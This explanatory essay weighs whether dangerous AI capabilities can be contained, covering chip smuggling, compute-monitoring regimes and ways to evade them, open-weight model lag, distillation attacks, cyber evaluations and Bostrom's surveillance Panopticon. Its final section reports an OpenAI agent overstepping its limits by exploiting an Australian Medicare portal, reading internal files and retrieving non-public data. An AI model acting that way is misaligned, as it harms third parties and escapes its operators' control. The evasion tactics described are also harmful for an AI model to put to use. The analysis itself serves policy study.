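The embargo probably did slow the Soviet Union. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own work, and the CIA soon afterwards reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* puts more weight on the Soviet economy, which could not make good use of the technology it obtained. The Soviet state kept photocopiers under guard, so it was unlikely to encourage ordinary people to experiment with computers. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* disagrees, saying of the embargo that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They differ partly over what the embargo was meant to achieve. CoCom did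 not stop the Soviet Union from threatening NATO for four decades, but it may have helped to keep Soviet computing some years behind.

The United States requires a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. It can enforce this rule because the industry is so concentrated. Barnett explains that a handful of factories make virtually all of the best AI chips, and that those factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print the circuits. But once the chips leave the factory, a smuggler can send them through a country with looser rules.

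In October 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against the owner of a Californian computer company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The indictment alleges that he told manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, which needed no licence, and then shipped them on, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A larger case concerns about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American company Super Micro. The conspirators allegedly sold the servers to a firm in Bangkok and sent them to China, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. They also allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels from real Nvidia equipment and stuck the labels on dummies to fool inspectors. Super Micro's co-founder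 has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

Enforcement has increased. In November 2026 the American government announced a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects of diverting chips, but it has not charged the company. In the same statement, the government said there were 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

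Nobody outside the trade knows how many restricted chips have been smuggled into China. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres under construction in western China could hold 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and that American officials believe at least that many have already been smuggled in. The officials are anonymous, and no method is given for their estimate. If it is roughly right, China has smuggled in more than the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett says training a leading model may take, though chips of different types in scattered buildings are less useful than the same number in one place.

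Some buyers may not need to smuggle chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation which found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced chips. Some of these companies then leased or sold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

The United States has loosened some chip export controls and tightened others. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip from its previous generation. By December 2026 the Commerce Department had said that shipments of advanced chips to five other countries would need licences, with an exception for businesses headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Because the government has partly relaxed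 its own controls, the smuggling figures don't show what consistent controls could do.

Analysts disagree about what export controls have achieved so far. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) says the restrictions have given the United States a commanding lead in key parts of the competition, but doubts whether the lead will last. An article for the think tank CEPA argues that export controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but not by enough to give the United States an advantage. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is good at absorbing and improving the technology it obtains. All three would be consistent with the controls causing a delay of uncertain length.

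These controls are aimed at a large industrial state. They also keep a terrorist group from training a leading model of its own, since it could hardly smuggle 100,000 chips, but they don't keep it from running a model that somebody else has released. One purchase order in the Californian case was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and each server contained several of the chips needed to run such a model. A group much poorer than Aum could afford one, and renting a server would cost far less.

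### Barnett's plan to limit training

Training a model takes far more chips than using one, so Barnett proposes that governments preserve the ability to control training. Under the international regime he describes, states would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute. To enforce the limit, they would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, where technical checks would detect forbidden training. They would track chips from the factory and allow new ones to go only to these centres. They would also inspect one another's sites and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing AI models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

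The regime would break down if too many chips were hidden from inspectors. Smugglers leave no reliable records, and a state that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Governments might also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Inspection is easier because most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, but finding most of it would not be enough. If inspectors located 95 per cent of ten million chips, the missing half a million would be several times the number needed for a leading model.

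Developers might also split one large training run among many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor, and link them over the internet. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or by asking internet providers to look for the unusual traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise it. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so governments would have to lower the monitoring threshold as algorithms improve.

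A ban on some kinds of research would be hard to verify, since researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate. But Barnett argues that relatively few people can advance the most capable models, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might give itself away. Recruitment would reveal less if AI systems came to do the research themselves.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or checking that a chip factory had shut down. They rated more ambitious tools, including chips that report their own location or limit their own use, as much less ready, at a level where tools lack even working prototypes. In 2026 Barnett still wanted such mechanisms to move beyond early demonstrations and withstand attacks by states. Governments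 that didn't trust the monitoring could switch chips off and let rivals confirm it, but then nobody could use the chips.

The larger obstacle is political. CoCom's members could restrict their own exports without Soviet permission, whereas Barnett's regime requires the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors. He cites the START nuclear arms treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Those treaties limited weapons that neither side sold to the public, but AI companies earn money from their models and lobby against restrictions, and voters may come to depend on the models.

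### What makes a technology containable

A government can limit the spread of a dangerous capability by controlling a physical input only if that input is both necessary and scarce. Glass is necessary in Bostrom's story, but everyone has it. Enriched uranium meets both conditions. Advanced chips meet them for training a leading AI model but not for running one.

Control is also easier when there are few suppliers, because officials can inspect five factories more thoroughly than five thousand workshops. Governments can sometimes concentrate supply in this way. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Barnett similarly recommends that small customers rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.

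Large facilities are hard to hide. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have been suspicious of the Bangkok firm because it lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space its servers would have needed. Aum's biological work, by contrast, took place in ordinary-looking buildings, and the police who visited one did not realise what was happening there.

Slow production gives inspectors more time to discover a secret project. If they have a 20 per cent chance of discovering one in any given year, they have a 67 per cent chance of discovering a five-year project before it finishes (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), but a less than 2 per cent chance of discovering one that takes a month. A reactor takes years to build, and new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, but anyone with a fast connection can download an AI model in an afternoon.

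Nuclear weapons have all four features, so they remain the best example of containment. Training a leading AI model has them to a lesser degree. Biological weapons have few of them, so containment depends heavily on the skill required and on supervising laboratories and suppliers. An open-weight model that runs on a few chips has almost none, so a government that wants to keep the model's most dangerous uses from spreading has to act before release or control something else the user needs.

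## How long a restriction lasts as costs fall

Limits on training work only while training is expensive, and training gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from these examples and ask who gains when training becomes cheaper.

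### The access effect and the performance effect

A developer's money buys compute, and the compute produces a model with a certain level of performance. If H gives the compute that a sum of money i will buy, and A gives the performance that this compute will yield, then the performance a developer gets for its money is

A(H(i))

Both H and A improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of AI computing that a dollar bought doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year, close to the factor of 3.8 implied by the fall from $1,000 to $5.

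Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of more efficient training: more people can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and a given budget buys a better model (the *performance effect*). Suppose a university laboratory can spend $100,000 on training and a company can spend $100 million. If training becomes ten times more efficient, the laboratory can train a model that used to cost $1 million, and the company can train one that would have cost $1 billion. The company still has a thousand times as much to spend, so it will usually reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before the laboratory does.

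This simple version assumes that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. But large companies keep some of their algorithms secret and have raised their spending faster than anyone else, so their lead can grow. They also employ many of the skilled researchers that a large training run needs. However, a lead shrinks when there is little left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost no accuracy. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the biggest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

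### The arithmetic of delay

How long that time lasts is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the first model with some dangerous capability costs C0 to train, a small group can afford C1, and the cost of matching the model falls by a factor of k each year. The group then has to wait t years, where

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(k)

If the model costs $100 million and the group has $100,000, the cost must fall a thousandfold. Drawing on Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025), Barnett estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table uses both ends of that range and two illustrative values in between, 6 and 16. Barnett's range covers only algorithms, so the last column adds the effect of cheaper chips, assuming the compute a dollar buys continues to double every two years.

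| Yearly fall in compute needed (k) | Years to fall from $100 million to $100,000 | Years if chips also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 1.6 |

A mistake about the starting cost matters less than a mistake about k. If the first model cost $1 billion instead of $100 million, the wait would grow by 2.1 years at the slowest rate and by seven months at the fastest.

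The estimates of k differ so much partly because researchers mean different things by matching a model. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as how well a model predicts the next word, from capabilities, such as whether it can solve a coding problem. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability can appear abruptly, so the two measures can give very different estimates of the savings for the same pair of models.

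The estimated rate also depends on the period studied, even within one field. Hernandez and Brown (2020), whom Pilz and colleagues cite, found that the compute needed to match an early image classifier fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) extended the analysis to 2022 and found a factor of about 2.5 a year. Our small group would wait almost thirteen years at the first rate and about seven and a half at the second.

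The measured fall in training compute also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how much compute was used to train some of the models. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, scored 147.4 and took about 86 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 and took about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 therefore gives a much faster fall than comparing it with GPT-5. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for both American models as speculative.

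Savings like these don't necessarily come from better algorithms. The American companies may have used more compute than they needed, or Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models. The cause hardly matters for the formula, which depends on how fast the total cost falls. But it matters to a government that wants to slow the fall, because it may be easier to interfere with copying than with ideas.

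### How far behind the open models are

The formula also assumes that the group must train its own model. If somebody richer trains one and publishes the weights, the group doesn't have to wait for costs to fall. The relevant lead time is then how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the leading open-weight models had lagged the leading closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average is more reliable than any one comparison because individual scores are imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a similar lag of around three months for October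 2025.

The most recent figure, from December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each major open model, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on another index to when the open model's weights became public. When the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If every Chinese company had stopped publishing weights, the lag by this measure would have been about six months instead of three.

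Raschka points out that companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything, in which case the full lead time, counted from the day a capability first exists, is longer than his figures. Public tests may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. However, people who run private tests often use outside hosting firms for Chinese models, and a firm that runs a model badly will make the gap look bigger than it is.

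Averages across many subjects are also a poor guide to any particular danger, so the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

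The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

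AISI trusts the first test more because the second used only a few simulated networks, none of which had defenders who fought back or penalties for setting off an alarm. AISI also made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. It cautions against applying the result to other subjects, such as biology. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the lag did differ outside hacking, with the model four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall.

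Later results on hacking don't show whether the gap is still narrowing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) places GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind on an Epoch AI index. That index differs from AISI's tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened. GLM-5.3, released in August, came closer in Anthropic's own tests. It built complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in April (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that the open release of GLM-5.3 is dangerous, but the result is consistent with a lag of a few months on some tasks.

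These lags are much shorter than the waits in the table because Moonshot and Z.ai are well-funded companies, not small groups. The access effect reaches such companies long before it reaches anyone with $100,000, and when one of them publishes its weights, everyone else can use the model immediately. If no company published a model with the dangerous capability, and nobody stole one, a small group would have to wait until it could afford to train its own, which could take years. But a single company in any country could end that wait by publishing its weights.

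### Learning from a stronger model

A company can catch up faster by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The company sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, so it doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Distilling a competitor's model is more contentious. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It says that distillation lets a competitor acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting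 Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a broader accusation, describing distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and crediting it with significantly shorter development times. China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said that the technique is common throughout the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

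Anthropic and the agencies both have reasons to stress how much their rivals gained from copying, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation. By the formula, if distillation cut the cost of matching a model tenfold, it would shorten the wait by 2.1 years at the slowest rate in the table and by about seven months at the fastest.

Unlike a better algorithm, distillation requires access to the teacher model. Nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself, and a developer that sells access can look for suspicious accounts. But Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought records of other people's conversations with American models, which is much harder to stop because the conversations came from legitimate accounts.

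Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than leading American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this fits the allegations against the company. This may be because American companies block many hacking requests, which would leave fewer useful answers to copy. If so, refusing those requests also makes hacking ability harder to copy into other models. But this is a guess about one model, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking.

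### Training on scattered machines

Splitting a training run among small clusters can shorten lead time, as well as help hide the run from inspectors. Barnett stresses that it still takes a large amount of compute, so it doesn't make a model cheaper. It raises C1 in the formula because people can combine chips they couldn't otherwise use together. If a hundred groups with $100,000 each pooled their machines, they would have $10 million in total, and at the slowest rate the wait would fall from 6.3 years to 2.1.

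That example overstates what the groups could do, because connections over the internet are much slower than those inside a data centre and would waste some of the compute. A hundred groups would also have to trust one another, and people who plan mass murder can't recruit very openly. A government that wanted to evade a treaty would be in a much better position, since it could run all the sites itself. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of any cluster that inspectors don't monitor, which would make it harder to fit a large model into a small site.

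Barnett thinks the spread of such techniques is difficult to reverse and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, since researchers won't forget a better method. He thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as chips. The formula supports this view, because slowing progress enough to reduce k from 16 to 4 would double the wait in our example, from 2.5 years to 5. He thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if progress continued until one consumer graphics processor could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

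### Whether cheaper training defeats containment

So premise 2 looks right about the direction of costs, at least for AI, but that alone doesn't show that containment fails. The performance effect suggests that the most capable systems will stay with a few large developers, whom a government can supervise even after older abilities have spread. This matters where the danger comes from having a better model than one's opponent. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that defenders with the most advanced models might find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

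Other capabilities are dangerous once they reach a fixed level, however far ahead the leading company is. Suppose a model needs a score of 100 to guide a beginner through making a deadly virus. One company reaches 100 first. Two years later its best model scores 200, and dozens of groups have models that score 100. Those groups are far behind, but the virus is as deadly as it was two years earlier. Even if the lag holds steady at four months, anyone may be able to download a model four months from now that can do whatever the best closed model can do today.

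A model can be far behind the best models and still pass a fixed threshold, as Kimi K3 did. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, had reached step 11 on average. The testers also asked for exploits against the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20.

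One success in ten attempts is a small sample, but an attacker can try again. If the true rate were 10 per cent and the attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, earlier failures might alert the defenders, which could not happen in the simulation. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern on a different test. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on that test at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and K3 has since done so too, although the best closed models remain clearly ahead.

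Limits on compute offer more protection when an attack needs a lot of it. A group with one server can't run thousands of copies of a model for months to break into different networks. This is the only reply considered here that works against a capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, and it works only when the harm requires large-scale use. The other replies are about who has the best model, which doesn't matter once a weaker model can do the harm.

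Even this protection is weakening, because running a model is getting cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. In November 2026 the testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of its objectives in two simulated break-ins at $2 to $3 an attempt. A restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 per cent at $17 to $46, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a *WIRED* report. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor match the best models from a year or less earlier. In October 2026 Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public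 but hadn't yet reached users, for about $1,000 each.

The cost of running a model is hardly an obstacle to an attack that needs only a few good answers. Someone who wants help with a virus may need a few weeks of conversation with one copy of a model, and the compute for that costs very little. They would still need a laboratory, supplies and practical skill.

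## Whether total surveillance could stop every attacker

A government that can't limit how many people have a dangerous capability has to stop attackers when they try to use it. According to premise 4, no state can stop them all. A state that watches everyone, with competent and loyal officers, is a better test of that claim than existing states, which don't watch most people most of the time. Real officers make mistakes and take bribes, but if containment is impossible, it should fail even without those problems.

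### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines such a state and calls its system the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. Everybody wears a neck tag with microphones and multidirectional cameras, which Bostrom deliberately gave the Orwellian name "freedom tag". The tag sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

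If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station staffed day and night. An officer there can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can do its job, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers.

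The system has to intercept attackers because the threat of prison doesn't deter someone willing to die. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could plausibly protect itself against a considerable share of easy mass-destruction weapons. Its success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from lawful activity.

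The government would also need to build its surveillance network before it knew of a specific danger. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could turn a laboratory's newly published result into a weapon. The government might then have only hours or days to respond, but the network would take years to build. The government could build it early and leave it mostly unused, though Bostrom admits this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests designing the network to work only with permission from several independent bodies.

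Bostrom counts the Panopticon's protective value as one reason for stronger surveillance, but he also gives several reasons against it. For example, surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, and people who felt they were always being recorded might become guarded and conventional. He doesn't recommend the Panopticon or judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

### What it would cost

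Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the state could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of equipment and staff costs. When his paper came out in 2019, monitoring the world's 7.7 billion or so people at that price would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), a little more than he says. It was 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries.

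Growth has since made the claim easier to defend. With about 8.3 billion people, the surveillance would cost about $1.16 trillion in 2026, which is just under 1 per cent of world GDP at market rates and a little over half a per cent at purchasing power parity. Market rates are the better guide for cameras and servers, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power parity is better for local staff.

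Staff might not be the main expense. If the software raised one alert per person per month and an officer spent ten minutes on each, the world would need about nine million officers. At $15,000 a year each, they would cost about $17 a year per person watched. Bostrom adds that the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. The poorest countries would still struggle to afford it. Where output per person is $1,000 a year, a cost of $140 per person would take 14 per cent of it, so richer countries would have to pay or accept gaps in the coverage.

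### How reliable interception would have to be

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. If each of them tries once, and the state has the same independent chance, s, of stopping each attempt, its chance of stopping them all is s⁸⁰⁰⁰.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successful attacks | Chance that no attack succeeds |
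|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.9987% | 0.1 | 90% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of complete prevention, the state can let through no more than about one attempt in 76,000. Gaps in coverage alone could make that impossible. If 1 per cent of the world's people lived in countries without the system, about 80 of the 8,000 attackers would be unwatched, and others might move there. Bostrom therefore says that if a germ could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack adequate controls. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and argues that the world would need an authority that could make it comply.

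Whether the state needs such high reliability depends on premise 5. It does if a single release of a germ could kill billions. But if each successful attack killed a million people, 1,200 would have to succeed to kill 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A state that stopped slightly more than 85 per cent of the 8,000 attempts would keep the death toll below that. It would therefore have far more room for error than with the germ, although the economy might collapse well before the threshold was reached, and the loss of hundreds of cities would still be a catastrophe.

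### False alarms

A state can stop every attacker by locking everyone up, so we also have to ask how many innocent people it would suspect. Suppose the software detects 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 of the 8,000 plotters, along with about 8 million innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged would be a plotter.

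Bostrom expects that if an easily made nuclear weapon had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That support wouldn't make the policy just. With 7,920 plotters, that ratio would mean locking up 792,000 innocent people. The software in the example flags ten times as many, so its error rate would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.01 per cent to match it.

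The Panopticon wouldn't jail everyone it flagged, because an officer would review each case first. Suppose the officers clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and recognise 99 per cent of the plotters. That leaves about 80,000 innocent suspects and 7,841 plotters, or roughly ten innocent people for each plotter, which is well within Bostrom's limit. But the officers would have let 79 plotters go, on top of the 80 that the software missed. A second check of this kind protects innocent people but lets more plotters escape. The state could miss fewer plotters by treating weaker signs as suspicious, but it would then flag more innocent people.

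The number of false alarms also depends on how often the software assesses each person. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people once a year, officers have 8 million false alarms to deal with, compared with 2.9 billion a year if it flags that many every day. A tag that records continuously is closer to the daily case, although it also gives the state many more chances to notice a real plot.

Governments could use weak evidence in less drastic ways. Bostrom mentions denying suspects the necessary equipment and materials instead of jailing them, or making only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. A list would make false alarms much rarer, but it would miss any attacker who had never attracted attention.

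### How many people would try

The figure of one in a million is an assumption, because nobody has counted the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks people vary so much that some small share would choose any act, however reckless or self-defeating, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He points to hackers who have disabled city services to extort money, but accepts that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

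Airline pilots provide a rough check, since they already have the power to kill many people at once. Investigators concluded that a captain deliberately crashed a Mozambican airliner in 2013, killing all 33 people aboard, and that a co-pilot did the same with a Germanwings flight in 2015, killing all 150. There are a few hundred thousand airline pilots, so two cases suggest a rate nearer to one in a hundred thousand than one in a million, even though airlines screen their pilots. But someone who would crash a full airliner doesn't necessarily want to destroy civilisation, so the comparison may well overstate how many attackers would remain.

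The record of terrorism is more reassuring. Most terrorist groups want territory, political change or recruits, and would gain nothing from a catastrophe that killed their own supporters. The few attackers who might be exceptions have rarely had both the intent and the skill to cause one. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to but lacked the skill. Whoever posted the anthrax letters was skilled enough, but advised readers of the first letters to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, but used hijacked airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001.

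If only one in a thousand of the 8,000 were competent, the state would face eight serious attackers. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it would need to stop 98.7 per cent of attempts instead of 99.9987 per cent. Surveillance is therefore much more promising while an attack still takes rare skill. But the reassuring record comes from a world in which these weapons are hard to make. Some people who try fail because of the difficulty, and others are presumably discouraged from trying. If the weapons became as easy to make as premise 2 supposes, there could be many more attempts.

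Attempts may not be independent, either. Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give other people the idea. A single flaw in the system can also let many attacks through. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the software has a blind spot which every plotter discovers, and that otherwise it catches them all. The state would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping every attack, the same as in the last row of the table, even though it would stop only 90 per cent of attempts on average. But if the blind spot existed, all 8,000 attacks would succeed.

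Attackers who can fail unnoticed and try again make the state's task harder. If each made ten attempts, the state would have to stop 99.99987 per cent of 80,000 attempts. Slow preparation makes the task easier, as it does with a secret reactor. If officers have an even chance of noticing a plot each week, they have a 99.9992 per cent chance of noticing it within 17 weeks. Even this mediocre detection exceeds what the table requires. If someone can prepare an attack in an afternoon, officers have only one chance to notice it.

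Surveillance can catch a slow plot only if the plot looks different from ordinary life. A microbiologist secretly growing a deadly germ may look the same every week as colleagues doing ordinary work, so watching for longer adds little. Premise 4 is therefore most convincing for attacks that are quick or easily disguised and could kill billions at once. A state like Bostrom's might well stop nearly everyone attempting an attack that takes months of unusual activity.

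### When a computer carries out the attack

Bostrom expects the tags to work against computer crime too. The authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. He is less confident about the digital world than the physical one, partly because of tools that hide messages and identities. Watching the screen should work against someone who types out an attack by hand, but it is less useful against someone who uses an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself. The person may type one harmless-looking sentence and leave the rest to a server abroad, and a camera can't record the server's computation.

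An incident in Australia shows how this can happen even when nobody intends an attack. In June 2026 OpenAI was using an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research public spending on medical care. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, puts the break-in at about four or five in the morning on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States). The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal program files, retrieved non-public data, and created a small test file on the server.

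The harm was small. The portal held only aggregated figures, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But detection was very slow. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, they emailed the public tip-off address of the agency that runs Medicare. The agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

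Tags on every Australian would have recorded nothing useful, because nobody in Australia took part. OpenAI's staff, if tagged, would probably have been seen doing routine research. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", and if that is right, there was no plotter whose behaviour could have revealed the attack. The estimate of 8,000 attackers and premise 3 both cover people who want to cause harm, so they leave out actions by an AI agent that nobody wanted.

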